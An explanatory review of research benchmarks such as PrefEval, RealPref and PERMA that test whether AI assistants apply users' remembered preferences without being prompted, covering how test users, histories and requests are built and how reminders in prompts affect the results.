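# Testing whether AI assistants apply remembered preferences without being asked

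## What the test measures and why recall is not enough

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones, so that people don't have to repeat themselves. Someone who mentions a nut allergy in March expects the assistant to leave nuts out of a recipe in June. Since 2025, researchers have built several benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) to test whether assistants do this without being asked.

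*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of these benchmarks, PrefEval, with an example. A user tells the assistant, "I don't like jazz," and later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans. Jazz attractions are popular there, so an assistant that gives a generic answer will recommend them.

A tester can check for this preference in two ways. The first is a recall question, such as "What music do I dislike?" It names the topic, makes clear that the answer is in an earlier conversation, and has one right answer. The second is an uncued task, where a stored preference should shape the answer but the request neither mentions the preference nor calls for recall. For example, the tester can ask what to do in New Orleans and see whether the reply includes jazz clubs. Zhao and colleagues wrote all their requests so that a generic reply would probably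 violate the preference, which makes failures easy to see.

An assistant can recall that a user dislikes jazz when asked about their taste in music, yet ignore this when planning their trip to New Orleans. This can happen for two reasons. First, if its software searches old conversations for text that resembles the request, it will find the sentence about jazz when the request contains "music" and "dislike", but "New Orleans" will bring up old conversations about travel instead. Second, even with the sentence about jazz in front of it, the language model can write a fluent travel answer that looks complete but ignores the preference, because nothing in the request shows that anything is missing.

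*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) found a large gap between recalling preferences and acting on them. The study tested 16 systems with a recall question and an uncued task for each of 1,000 preferences. The utilization rate is the number of preferences a system both recalled and acted on, divided by the number it recalled. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99.3% of the preferences that users had stated outright but acted on only about two-thirds of what it could recall, and no system did better than that overall. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, had a utilization rate of 16.3%. Guessing cannot explain the recall scores, since the models answered fewer than 3% of the recall questions correctly without the conversations. The simulated histories also made the test easier because each preference appeared in a single passage with few competitors, so Feng and colleagues expect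 a wider gap in real use.

Newer models show the same split. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on 50 real group chats, with GPT-5.6-terra writing the replies. With EverMemOS, a program that condenses and organises past messages, the model recovered 62% of the facts that the recall questions asked for, against 57% when it read the whole chat. On open requests for help, it did worse with EverMemOS, scoring 0.247 against 0.431 with the whole chat. Because the two kinds of score are on different scales, only the ranking of the two setups can be compared between them.

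Hu and colleagues then tracked 497 memories that were each needed both to answer a recall question and to help with a request. Across six memory programs, 21–27% of these memories were recalled for the question but not used for the request. Of the unused memories, 36% never reached the model because the request did not resemble them. The other 64% were in the model's input, but the reply did not reflect them. The test used group chats, which are more about meeting times and shared plans than one person's tastes, so the percentages may not carry over to an assistant with a single user.

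### Four abilities behind one reply

Zhao and colleagues separate four abilities that a good answer about New Orleans requires. The first is preference inference, which means working out what the user likes or dislikes from what they have said. This is easy when the preference is explicit, as in "I don't like jazz." It is harder when the preference is implicit. The user may turn down every jazz club in a list of suggestions, or reveal a preference while asking for help with something else. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to polish an email that happens to reveal a peanut allergy. In Feng and colleagues' test, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of the preferences that users had stated outright and 37.2% of those that came up in passing.

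The next ability is long-context retrieval, which means finding the preference again after many turns on other subjects. Preference following is the ability to write a reply that fits the preference once it is known. The reply must also be helpful, so PrefEval counts it as an error if an assistant avoids jazz by recommending nothing in New Orleans.

Zhao and colleagues call the fourth ability personalization proactiveness, the initiative to use the other three when the user has only asked a question about travel. A recall question cannot measure this initiative, because the user is asking for the preference directly. A reminder to consider the user's preferences also removes the need for initiative. Most models in PrefEval scored below 10% after ten turns of unrelated talk, but did much better with such a reminder. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), a later benchmark, also found that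 many models lack this initiative when they write their own replies.

A proactive assistant also has to judge when a preference is irrelevant. For example, a user's dislike of jazz shouldn't affect the choice of a present for a friend who loves it. *BenchPreS* (2026) and *PairPref* (2026) test for over-application, the opposite of failing to apply a relevant preference.

### How an assistant holds a history

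A large language model (LLM) keeps no record of its users between conversations. It works from its context, the text it receives along with the request. Developers measure this text in tokens (words or pieces of words). The assistant can use information about a user only if the context includes it, and developers have several ways of adding it.

The simplest method is to put the user's whole history in the context. This full-history condition has no search step that could miss the remark about jazz, but models use information less reliably as the text around it grows. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o answered 87% of the benchmark's questions correctly when it saw only the relevant conversations and 61% when it saw a full history of about 115,000 tokens. Current models handle long texts better than GPT-4o did, but rereading a whole history for every request is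 still expensive.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces how much text the model has to process. The software converts each past exchange into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the new request, and passes only the closest matches to the model. In PrefEval's version, the model received a handful of exchanges. The method works well when the request resembles the memory, but in an uncued task it may not.

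A memory system does more of the processing before a request arrives. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of system into two operations. ADD takes in finished conversations and may index them, extract facts from them or update a profile of the user. SEARCH takes a new request and returns a set number of stored items. This can greatly reduce the amount of text the model receives. The histories in PERMA ran to about 34,000 tokens, and one product, Supermemory, passed the model an average of 94 tokens per request. But compression also adds ways to lose a preference. In trials in August 2024, Wu and colleagues saw ChatGPT record facts correctly and then alter them as it condensed its notes, while Coze, another commercial assistant, often failed to record what users told it indirectly.

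Some assistants use a plain notes file. The model writes short notes about the user after a conversation, and the software includes the whole list in every later conversation. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reproduces this with a bulleted list in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's first message. The software doesn't search the notes when the user makes a request, so the dislike of jazz is sure to reach the model if the model wrote it down.

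A test score therefore reflects both the model and its memory arrangement. To compare arrangements, researchers keep the backbone, the model that writes the replies, the same. Results so far disagree on whether a memory system helps an assistant use the information it has. With GPT-4o-mini as the backbone, Feng and colleagues found that a memory system called Mem0 raised the utilization rate from 16.3% to 54.6%. With GPT-5.6-terra, every memory system Hu and colleagues tried did worse on requests for help than the full chat. A likely explanation is that a weak model gains more from a short list of facts than it loses in detail, while a strong model has less to gain, but the two tests differ in so many other ways that this remains a guess.

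### Two test formats and the distance from the preference

A probe is one test item, given to the assistant at a chosen point in the user's history. In a one-shot multiple-choice probe, the assistant sees the history, the request and several possible replies, and picks one with no second try. Scoring is simple because a program only has to compare the choice with the answer key. The weakness is that the options may show the model a reply it would never have written itself, such as an itinerary without jazz.

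The other main format is a conversation with a user simulator, a second language model that plays the user. The simulator is given the user's true preferences, objects or adds detail when a reply falls short, and often decides when the task is done. Testers can then measure how often the first reply was good enough and, when it wasn't, how much correction the simulated user had to give.

A single free-text reply falls between these and needs a marker, usually an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores replies against written criteria. PrefEval's judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, which answered four yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it violated the preference, acknowledged it, invented a preference the user never had, and helped with the request. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of these evaluations by hand and found 5% of them wrong.

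Whatever the format, testers also decide how long after the user reveals a preference the probe should come. They can measure this distance in turns, tokens or whole conversations. Zhao and colleagues inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. Making the same request at several distances helps testers tell whether an assistant failed to register the preference at all or lost track of it later.

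### From fact recall to the use of preferences

The first widely used tests of long-term memory mostly tested fact recall. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, February 2024) introduced LoCoMo, which tests models with questions about long conversations. Some of the questions require the model to combine several facts or work out when something happened. LongMemEval followed in October with 500 questions covering five abilities, including noticing that a fact has changed and admitting that the user never supplied the answer. One of its seven question types goes beyond recall by asking for a personalised reply, which an LLM judge marks against a description of what the user would want.

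*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later showed how much the original LoCoMo questions leave out. In its example, a user preparing for an important exam wants to minimise distractions, and much later asks whether to start a new television series. There is no fact to look up, and "yes" would be a reasonable answer for anyone else. Li and colleagues placed requests like this in LoCoMo's conversations and removed those whose wording resembled the earlier remark. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tested, scored 71.8 on the original questions and 26.1 on the new ones. Some of that gap may come from harder items, since the two sets differ, but all 17 models and memory arrangements scored at least 23 points lower on the new set.

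Two benchmarks from 2025 focused on preferences. PrefEval paired 1,000 preferences with requests and expressed each preference in three ways. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, which added users whose tastes change, such as a pizza lover who discovers a gluten allergy and now needs different recommendations. Its seven types of request range from recalling a fact to applying a known taste in an unfamiliar area, and the model chooses among four replies to each request. Leading models chose correctly 60–70% of the time when recalling facts or tracking changes, and 30–50% of the time when they had to work the user's current situation into a reply. Guessing would give 25%.

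PERMA, from March 2026, combined the two main formats, multiple-choice probes and simulated conversations. Liu and colleagues ran both along a timeline of conversations built for each simulated user. They set checkpoints before any relevant preference had appeared, directly after the relevant conversations, and at the end of the timeline, after sessions on other topics. The first checkpoint measures how well a model does by default, which gives a baseline for judging how much the history adds.

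These papers use the term "zero-shot" in different ways. In PrefEval it means that the assistant gets the history and the request with no reminder to consider preferences, which is the sense that matters for uncued tasks. Liu and colleagues use it both for multiple-choice probes that the model answers in one go and for performance at the checkpoint before any relevant preference exists. Jiang and colleagues use it to mean that the prompt contains no worked examples. In PrefEval's zero-shot condition, where models wrote their own replies, most stayed below 10% after ten turns. In PERMA's basic one-shot test, where models chose among ready-made replies, they scored between 66% and 88%. Because the tasks differ, the higher scores are not evidence that assistants improved between 2025 and 2026.

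## Writing the user, the history and the task

An uncued task needs a user with known preferences, a history that reveals them, and a request whose answer should reflect them. A mistake in any of these can produce a score that has little to do with memory. For instance, if most people share the preference, an assistant can satisfy it without reading the history.

### Choosing preferences that a model cannot guess

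*Towards Natural Personalization* introduces RealPref, a benchmark with 100 invented users, and gives a dislike of fast food as an example of a preference to avoid something. A model that suggests a salad to a user with this preference may have remembered the dislike, or it may suggest salads to everyone.

RealPref therefore sets five requirements for the preferences. They must cover varied topics, fit the user's background, and be unusual enough that common sense would not suggest them. They must also include some that are not healthy or socially approved, such as a taste for noisy places or late-night fast food, because assistants tend to give sensible advice by default. Each preference also needs a stated reason, which helps a tester work out what else the user would probably want.

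To create the users, the team took 150 one-sentence descriptions of people from PersonaHub, a public collection of a billion such descriptions, and discarded the unnatural ones. GPT-4.1 expanded the remaining 137 into profiles with details such as age, job and marital status, and the team kept 100 of these profiles. GPT-4.1 then wrote 12 preferences for each user, and 10 per user passed checks by people and a model. Each preference came with an event that explained how the user acquired it.

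A preference should fit the user's background to be believable, but the closer the fit, the easier it is to guess from the user's age or job. Guessable preferences also end up in tests despite the rules against them. In one of RealPref's examples, a user called Emma prefers herbal tea and fresh fruit to sugary sodas and packaged sweets because she values a balanced lifestyle, but many assistants would recommend the fruit to anyone.

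A tester can catch such items by running each request without the history. In *CUE-Mem*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for a multiple-choice benchmark with conversations in text, images and audio. They had two models answer every question three times without the history, and dropped a question if all six answers were right. On the remaining recommendation questions, the same models scored 26–31% without the history, compared with 25% for guessing. The filter is lenient, since it keeps a question even if five of the six answers are right, but the low scores suggest that few easy questions remained.

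### Revealing the preference

The test designer must next decide how the user reveals the preference. Zhao and colleagues wrote each preference in PrefEval in three forms. In the explicit form, the user states it in a single sentence, such as "I don't like jazz." In the choice-based form, the user asks for something, the assistant offers several options, and the user accepts some or turns them down. For example, a user rejects the documentaries in a list of things to watch and asks for a comedy or a thriller. In the persona-driven form, the user mentions the preference in one sentence of a four- to eight-turn conversation about something else. A user might mention a severe gluten intolerance while asking about snacks.

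Zhao and colleagues call these two forms implicit. *Towards Natural Personalization* disputes this, because the user who rejects documentaries still says that they are uninteresting, and the user with the intolerance names it. The model has to find the sentence but has little to infer. RealPref has four forms, which range more widely. Its examples all express the same preference, that of a user who finds gym routines monotonous and would rather do something spontaneous, such as dancing at community events:

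- **Direct statement:** The user asks how to get fit and says straight away that gym workouts are boring and dancing is better.
- **Contextualised mention:** The user asks about cheap weekend activities, and states the preference only after the assistant has made some suggestions.
- **Stylistic expression:** The user avoids words such as "like" and "prefer", and instead remarks, "I've never understood how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every single day."
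- **Experience feedback:** The preference develops over several conversations. In the first, the user wants to start a fitness routine and asks how to avoid getting bored. In a later one, the user has joined a flash mob and reports that it was more fun than any gym session.

In the last form, the model is supposed to need all the conversations to work out the preference. The example doesn't quite meet this requirement, because the remark about the flash mob nearly reveals the preference on its own.

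The form in which users expressed a preference affected some models' scores much more than others'. When models wrote their own replies after about 37,000 tokens of history, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored highest with direct statements, lower with contextualised mentions, and lowest with the two implicit forms. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B showed no significant difference between any of the forms. The RealPref paper suggests that these models rarely used a preference unprompted, so how the user had expressed it mattered little. Testing the effect of form therefore requires a model that succeeds at least some of the time.

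When Zhao and colleagues reminded models to consider preferences, Claude and Llama models generally had more trouble with persona-driven dialogues than with choice-based ones, while Mistral models had more trouble with the choice-based ones.

A hint can also be too faint for anyone to fairly infer the preference. RealPref checked for this by showing people only the conversations that revealed a preference, then asking them a multiple-choice question about it. In a sample of 200, participants answered 98% of the questions correctly for stylistic expression and 96% for experience feedback. The multiple-choice format may have helped, but scores this high make it unlikely that many of the hints were too faint.

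Users can reveal some preferences without saying anything relevant. In CUE-Mem, Hu and colleagues placed hints in the background of photographs and voice messages, such as pet supplies at the edge of a selfie or a cat meowing while the user talks. A single hint is weak evidence, so the histories repeat such hints across conversations.

### Writing a request that a generic answer gets wrong

Zhao and colleagues wrote PrefEval's requests so that a generic answer would probably violate the user's preference. Otherwise, an assistant could give a good reply by luck, without using the preference. A tester can write such requests by starting with the preference, asking what an assistant would recommend to a stranger, and finding a situation where that recommendation would be wrong. For a user who dislikes jazz, a request about visiting New Orleans works because a generic answer would probably suggest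 jazz, which is unlikely for a ski resort.

The request must also avoid hinting at the answer. In an example from *Towards Natural Personalization*, the user prefers employers that offer unlimited sick days. "Which companies have the most generous sick leave policies?" is a bad request because it contains the preference. A better one says that the user is moving to Seattle and asks for a suitable company to work for. Hints can also be less obvious. For a user who likes traditional inns, the RealPref team rejected a request that mentioned wanting to be immersed in the local culture, because this would lead a model to traditional inns even if it ignored the preference.

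The team also excluded requests that contradict the preference. If someone who dislikes jazz asks for the best jazz clubs, the assistant can't tell whether the user has changed their mind or is asking for a friend, and a tester can't say which reply is right.

PrefEval's results roughly indicate how well its rule worked. In one condition, the user revealed a preference in a choice-based dialogue, then made the request after 300 turns of unrelated conversation. Without a reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet's replies met the preference 6.4% of the time on average. If the model was mostly ignoring the preference by then, this is close to the rate at which generic answers pass. Claude's rate ranged from 0% for travel activities to 15.4% for learning styles, so the rule was harder to satisfy for some topics than others.

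For some types of preference, it is also harder to write a task that a generic answer will clearly fail. RealPref distinguishes preferring one thing to another, disliking something, accepting only one thing, and liking something without minding the alternatives. A generic answer can clearly violate a dislike or an exclusive preference. But if a user enjoys jazz and is happy with other music too, an itinerary without jazz is less good than it could have been but doesn't violate the preference. A graded mark suits this kind of preference better than the pass-or-fail mark that suits dislikes and exclusive preferences. On RealPref's five-point scale for preference fit, a reply that leaves out something the user likes can still score 3, while one that recommends only what the user rejects scores 1.

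RealPref also has 300 requests about preferences that the history never reveals but that follow from ones it does. One user likes street food more than fine dining, quirky guesthouses more than hotel chains, and unconventional makeup. GPT-4.1 inferred from this that she would prefer independent films to blockbusters. RealPref requires such inferences to rest on the same underlying reason and to stay within neighbouring areas of life. The film example stretches the second condition, since plenty of people with unusual taste in hotels enjoy ordinary films. Models did worse on these requests than on the original ones, but a "wrong" answer to one of them is weaker evidence of a failure.

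### How PERMA builds a history

Liu and colleagues object to tests in which users tell the assistant their preferences, then unrelated text follows, and then the request. Real users mostly ask for help and reveal their preferences gradually as they react to the assistant's responses. PERMA is meant to reproduce this pattern in five steps.

The starting material comes from two earlier datasets. PRISM, a collection of feedback on language models from people in many countries, supplies profiles that include details such as age, education and country. PersonaLens, a benchmark for personal assistants, supplies short summaries of how each user interacted with an assistant in areas such as films, flights and hotels.

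GPT-4o then turns the summaries for each area into a timeline covering one to six months. The first entry is an "emergence" event, in which the user takes up the area and shows initial preferences. Every later entry is a "supplement" event, which adds to, refines or changes those preferences. Each entry has a date, a description, a goal for the conversation, and a note of any other areas it depends on. For example, a request about alarms may depend on the user's calendar.

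Next, a language model writes a conversation of five to ten turns for each entry, in order, so that later conversations can build on earlier ones. It must not give the user any preference that is not on the supplied list, and it is encouraged to have the user express preferences indirectly, as in "Maybe something lighter would suit me better." The model also records which preferences came up, and these notes become part of the answer key. It has to rewrite any conversation that is missing a preference.

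The fourth step merges the timelines for all areas into one, ordered by date, so a conversation about hotels may sit between others about music and banking. Finally, Liu and colleagues add the requests at PERMA's three checkpoints. These requests contain no preferences, and some involve several areas at once.

The result covers 10 users, 808 events, 2,166 preference details and 580 queries.

Conversations written this way are tidier than real ones, so Liu and colleagues made a second version with deliberate noise in what the user says. There are five kinds:

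| Kind of noise | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitted information | The user asks for advice about "that game" and names it only when the assistant asks which one. |
| Context switch | In the middle of planning a wine tasting, the user asks about hockey tickets. |
| Inconsistent preference | The user asks for the week's biggest conference, then says it is too crowded. |
| Several languages | The user asks about local wine tastings in French. |
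| Colloquial wording | The user wants a tech gathering and says to keep it "chill and small". |

In a third version, a language model rewrites each user message in the style of a random conversation from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, while keeping the meaning. A formal request for help with organising weekly family lunches becomes "Trying to set up weekly family lunches on Sundays with the whole gang." Liu and colleagues also insert WildChat conversations as filler, which more than triples the average history length to about 116,000 tokens.

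These changes affected scores less than one might expect. On multiple-choice questions about a single area, noise moved the scores of the ten models that read the whole history by less than two points. Restyling without the filler moved scores by about two points at most. Among memory systems, noise lowered Memobase's score from 73.3% to 68.3% but raised MemOS's from 81.1% to 85.3%. Liu and colleagues think that noise can draw attention to a preference, for example when a user corrects a request and states more clearly what they want. Testers therefore can't rely on noise to make a test harder.

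### A worked example: the hotel in Rome

One of PERMA's requests is "Can you help me find a hotel in Rome, Italy?", and the user adds only that they would like some good options. Liu and colleagues print what several memory systems retrieved for this request, and the dated entries show where the relevant preferences came from.

In late July, the user is considering a Radisson or a Hyatt. They then add that they want to be in the city centre or near cultural landmarks, with WiFi, free breakfast and a pool. In late August, while planning a trip with their spouse, they name Radisson, Hyatt and InterContinental as their preferred chains and ask for a four- or five-star hotel with a double room or a suite, a gym and a bar. In September they look for a luxurious hotel near Hagia Sophia in Istanbul, and for one in Tel Aviv near Bauhaus architecture and nightlife. In another conversation that month,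 they discuss a trip to Italy and mention an interest in art, history and cooking classes.

A good reply would therefore suggest central hotels in Rome from the three chains, with the rating and amenities the user prefers. It would leave out Bauhaus architecture, which the user wanted in Tel Aviv. The assistant has to collect details from several conversations and decide which ones apply to a new city.

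Also in September, the user asks for boutique hotels with a rich cultural heritage. This could be a change of taste, a wish for one trip, or a second preference alongside the chains. A reply recommending a historic boutique hotel in Rome would be easy to defend, so the writer of such a history must decide what the user now wants before scoring any replies.

The request is also easier than PrefEval's rule would allow, because many generic lists of hotels in Rome would feature central, well-rated places near famous sights and so meet several of the preferences by accident. Matching the preferred chains and the pool is stronger evidence that the assistant used what it remembered. The relevant material is not hard to find either, because the request and the earlier conversations all contain the word "hotel". Plain text search returned the user's list of chains. Supermemory's much shorter result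 included Istanbul, Hagia Sophia, nightlife and the trip to Italy, but no chain, star rating or amenity. Even a very capable model would have little chance of giving a good reply if it received only this result.

### Checking the finished material

Liu and colleagues had human experts check several parts of PERMA. Given the relevant conversations, the experts chose the right option for 97.75% of the multiple-choice questions. They judged that 98% of the noise edits matched the kind of noise requested. They gave the conversations an average of 1.99 out of 2 for covering what was planned in the timeline.

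The first figure matters most because it shows that the histories contain the evidence and that a careful reader agrees with the answer key. It doesn't show that the preferences are realistic. In a sample from the experts' marking form, a user wants to set up group chats on Facebook Messenger but switches to WhatsApp after the assistant says it works better with calendars and task lists. The answer key records WhatsApp as the user's preferred messaging app. This entry passes the check because the conversation supports it, but the user may have chosen WhatsApp only for this job.

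People don't always agree with an answer key about what suits someone. In CUE-Mem, Hu and colleagues gave participants the exact evidence for each question. Participants chose the expected recommendation 86.3% of the time when the evidence was explicit and 76.8% when it was implicit. On questions about concrete facts, they scored 93.6% and 88.7% respectively. A model's score on recommendations is hard to interpret without a human score like this, since 75% might be close to the best anyone could do.

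CUE-Mem also rejected more than half of its generated samples in a strict review. Automatic checks removed 42.8% of them for faults such as unnatural scripts, corrupted audio and hints that were too obvious. Twelve reviewers then spent about 550 hours on the remaining samples and removed 22.1% of those.

A blind comparison tested how realistic RealPref is. People who had not seen the dataset compared 100 of its preferences and conversations with 100 from PrefEval and chose the more consistent and plausible of each pair. RealPref won 69 comparisons, lost 13 and tied 18. *Towards Natural Personalization* acknowledges that newer language models gave RealPref an advantage. The comparison also did not test either dataset against conversations with real users.

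### Invented users, small numbers and shared models

The most obvious objection to these benchmarks is that their users are invented. These users have a list of preferences from the start and reveal them on schedule, while real people are vague, change their minds and often don't know what they want until they see it. The RealPref team accepts that its users may not capture this, but argues that real histories are private and that invented ones let a tester change one thing at a time, such as how the user words a preference. *Towards Natural Personalization* describes RealPref as a controlled diagnostic tool and proposes a long-term study with real people as a next step. The team's reasons justify comparisons within the benchmark, such as between explicit and implicit wording, but they offer less support for using a score to predict how often an assistant will disappoint its actual users.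 PERMA's profiles and filler have real sources, but its preferences and conversations are artificial. JARVIS-Bench, another benchmark, uses traces from real users.

PERMA also has only ten users. Liu and colleagues chose them from ten countries and from age groups ranging from 18–24 to over 65, but eight are men, and one person can't represent a country. Accuracy differed noticeably from user to user, so the 580 queries are less informative than 580 queries from different people, and small gaps between systems may depend on who was in the sample. RealPref has 100 users but only ten original preferences for each. With a fixed budget, a tester has to choose between many users and long, connected histories.

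The last objection is that a model may pick up hints more easily when a related model wrote them, because both tend to phrase things in the same way. PERMA used GPT-4o to plan its timelines and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller related model, to write the replies for every memory system in the test. GPT-4.1 generated RealPref, where GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored well above the other models when models wrote their own replies.

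Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this can inflate scores, and they offer the WildChat restyling as a remedy. Restyling barely changed the results, so familiar wording was probably not helping much. But it changed only the user's phrasing, not which preferences the model gave users or how those preferences developed. PERMA's other results show no obvious advantage for related models. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini scored 78.0% and Kimi K2.5, from a different developer, scored 88.2%. But GPT-4o-mini is small and old enough that it could have had some advantage and still scored lower. A more direct test would be to have a second model family write part of the dataset and see whether the ranking of the assistants changes.

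## Keeping reminders out of the instructions

Along with the user's request, developers give the model standing instructions, a heading above the stored memories, and sometimes a sentence before or after the request. Any of these can contain the hint that a tester has kept out of the request. Suppose someone who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans, and the system prompt says that every answer should reflect the user's tastes. The request still contains no hint, but the model no longer has to work out that those tastes matter.

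Zhao and colleagues measured how much difference such a hint makes by running PrefEval's requests with and without one.

### PrefEval's five conditions

PrefEval's 1,000 preferences cover 20 everyday topics such as restaurants, fitness and pets. Each preference comes in three forms, making 3,000 test items. In the main experiment, the user revealed the preference at the start of a conversation and made the request at the end. Zhao and colleagues filled the gap with real exchanges from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and 25 language models. The prompt was about 3,000 tokens long with ten turns of filler and about 100,000 tokens long with 300 turns.

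They compared five conditions:

- **Zero-shot:** The model gets the conversation and the request, and nothing else.
- **Reminder:** A sentence after the request asks the model to consider the earlier discussion and give an answer "consistent with my preference".
- **Self-critique:** The model answers, checks in two sentences whether its answer violated any preference the user had stated, and then rewrites it.
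- **Worked examples:** Before the request, the model reads five examples of good replies that reason from a preference, such as outdoor activities for someone with a phobia of insects. It is then asked to consider this user's own preferences.
- **RAG:** A search program finds the five past exchanges most similar to the request and adds them to the prompt.

Six models were tested in all five conditions. The table shows how often their free-text replies followed an explicit preference after ten turns, averaged over the 20 topics.

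| Model | Zero-shot | Reminder | Self-critique | Worked examples | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13% | 99% | 93% | 79% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16% | 92% | 91% | 77% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10% | 85% | 74% | 46% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12% | 46% | 87% | 49% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 90% | 90% | 56% | 91% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15% | 93% | 81% | 86% | 91% |

Adding a one-sentence reminder raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score from 13% to 99%. For every model except Llama 3 70B, the reminder worked about as well as, or better than, self-critique and worked examples.

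According to the paper's abstract, most models scored below 10% in the zero-shot condition after ten turns. That is true of the restaurant topic, where eight of the ten models did, but most of the averages over all topics are somewhat higher, as the table shows.

Like the reminder, the RAG prompt mentions preferences. It tells the model that the retrieved exchanges may contain information about them and asks it to follow any that are relevant. This wording, rather than the search, may have caused any improvement over zero-shot, so comparing RAG with the reminder is fairer. After ten turns, Claude 3 Sonnet did better with the reminder alone, so there is no sign that the search helped. After 300 turns, it followed 8% of preferences in the zero-shot condition, 55% with the reminder and 70% with RAG, so finding the right exchange did help at that distance.

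Zhao and colleagues tested the other four models, which were stronger, only on restaurants and only with and without the reminder. The scores are the share of replies that followed the preference:

| Model | Zero-shot, 10 turns | Zero-shot, 300 turns | Reminder, 10 turns | Reminder, 300 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
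| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

These figures rest on few requests. The published percentages imply 56 restaurant requests, so Gemini's drop from 0.09 to 0.05 at 300 turns is about two replies. GPT-4o's scores at 300 turns are doubtful, because Zhao and colleagues write that they skipped this test to save money, yet list results for it. Restaurants were also harder than most topics. Claude 3 Sonnet's zero-shot score after ten turns was 5% for restaurants, against 13% overall. PrefEval's public leaderboard uses the restaurant topic too, so its scores may be lower than a full run would give.

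### What the gap measures

The reminder removes most of the need for initiative, but the model must still infer the preference, find it again and follow it. The gap between the scores with and without the reminder is therefore an estimate of how often a model can use the preference but doesn't unless reminded.

The results for o1-preview show this most clearly. With the reminder, it scored 0.98 at both distances, so it could still find and follow the preference after 100,000 tokens. Without the reminder, its score fell from 0.50 to 0.14 because the longer conversation made it less likely to look for the preference.

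A small gap between a model's scores with and without a reminder can mean that it applies preferences unprompted or that it fails even when reminded. Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost no gap at 300 turns because it failed even with the reminder. Testers should therefore report both scores, since the gap alone would make Gemini look better at 300 turns than at ten.

The gap is also an imperfect measure of initiative. Besides prompting the model to act, the reminder indicates that the earlier discussion contains a relevant preference, so part of the gap may reflect help with retrieval. In PrefEval the reminder was also always correct, because every request had a matching preference. In ordinary use many requests have none, and a model told that one exists may invent it. Zhao and colleagues found that models invented more preferences when prompted to consider the user's preferences.

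The reminder can also understate what a model can do. Llama 3 70B reached 46% with the reminder but 87% when it criticised and rewrote its own answer. A tester who tried only the reminder would have concluded that the model usually couldn't find or follow the preference.

A training experiment suggests that much of the gap comes from habit. Zhao and colleagues had Mistral 7B write replies with the reminder, then trained it on those replies for 80% of the topics. The training carried over to the remaining topics, where the model did better without a reminder than the original had done with RAG.

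The conversation history can also act as a reminder. When Zhao and colleagues scattered preferences on other topics through a conversation, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the first preference more often. Even an earlier statement that contradicted the preference helped. They suspect that a conversation full of preferences leads the model to treat all of them as limits on its answers. Their test with additional preferences also included the reminder, so it is uncertain whether those preferences would help without it. Still, a history in which the user talks about little except their tastes may make a test easier than real use, where most conversations reveal nothing relevant. Testers can reduce this risk by including many ordinary requests in the history.

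### Reminders with newer models

PrefEval tested models from 2024. *Towards Natural Personalization* repeated the comparison on RealPref with seven other models, including GPT-5 from 2025 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 2026. Its reminder, placed before the request, is to "recall my preference indicated in the conversation history". This is at least as strong a hint as PrefEval's, because it specifies where the preference is.

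The reminder still helped. In one test, users had revealed their preferences gradually through reports of their experiences, and the history was about 142,000 tokens long. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini improved about as much with the reminder as with worked examples or RAG. The reminder added by far the fewest tokens, about 35 to a prompt of 147,000. Even models that did fairly well without help were therefore failing to use some preferences.

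RAG worked better than the reminder for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at this length, and for the two GPT-5 models when the history grew to about 247,000 tokens. RealPref's RAG prompt contains the reminder sentence word for word, so RAG's advantage must come from something else, most likely the retrieved exchanges. These models needed help finding the preference as well as a reminder to use it.

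The team also tested the reminder on RealPref's generalised preferences, which never appear in the history but follow from the user's other preferences. The histories in this test were shorter, at about 37,000 tokens.

With the reminder, the Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher on generalised preferences than they had on the original preferences without it. Failing to apply preferences unprompted had lowered their scores more than the extra step of reasoning had. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but they still scored lower than they had on the original preferences without the reminder. They were already using many preferences unprompted, so more of their remaining difficulty was with the reasoning.

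RealPref's "preference awareness" score may exaggerate the benefit of a reminder. It gives the lowest mark to any reply that doesn't mention or reflect the preference, and higher marks to replies that state it correctly. A model told to recall a preference is more likely to name it, so it could gain marks without giving better suggestions. The separate score for whether the suggestions fit the preference measures a reminder's effect better.

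### The hints in PERMA's prompts

Liu and colleagues write that PERMA's requests don't explicitly trigger a search for preferences, and so test whether assistants can "proactively leverage stored information". The requests fit this description, as the one about a hotel in Rome shows, but the prompts around them don't.

In the multiple-choice test, the prompt has a section headed "Your Memory", followed by the request and the options. The model must choose the most appropriate option "based on your memory" and reply with only its letter. The wording doesn't mention preferences, but it makes clear that the answer depends on the user's history. It could therefore prompt a model to check that history when it would otherwise have given generic advice about hotels.

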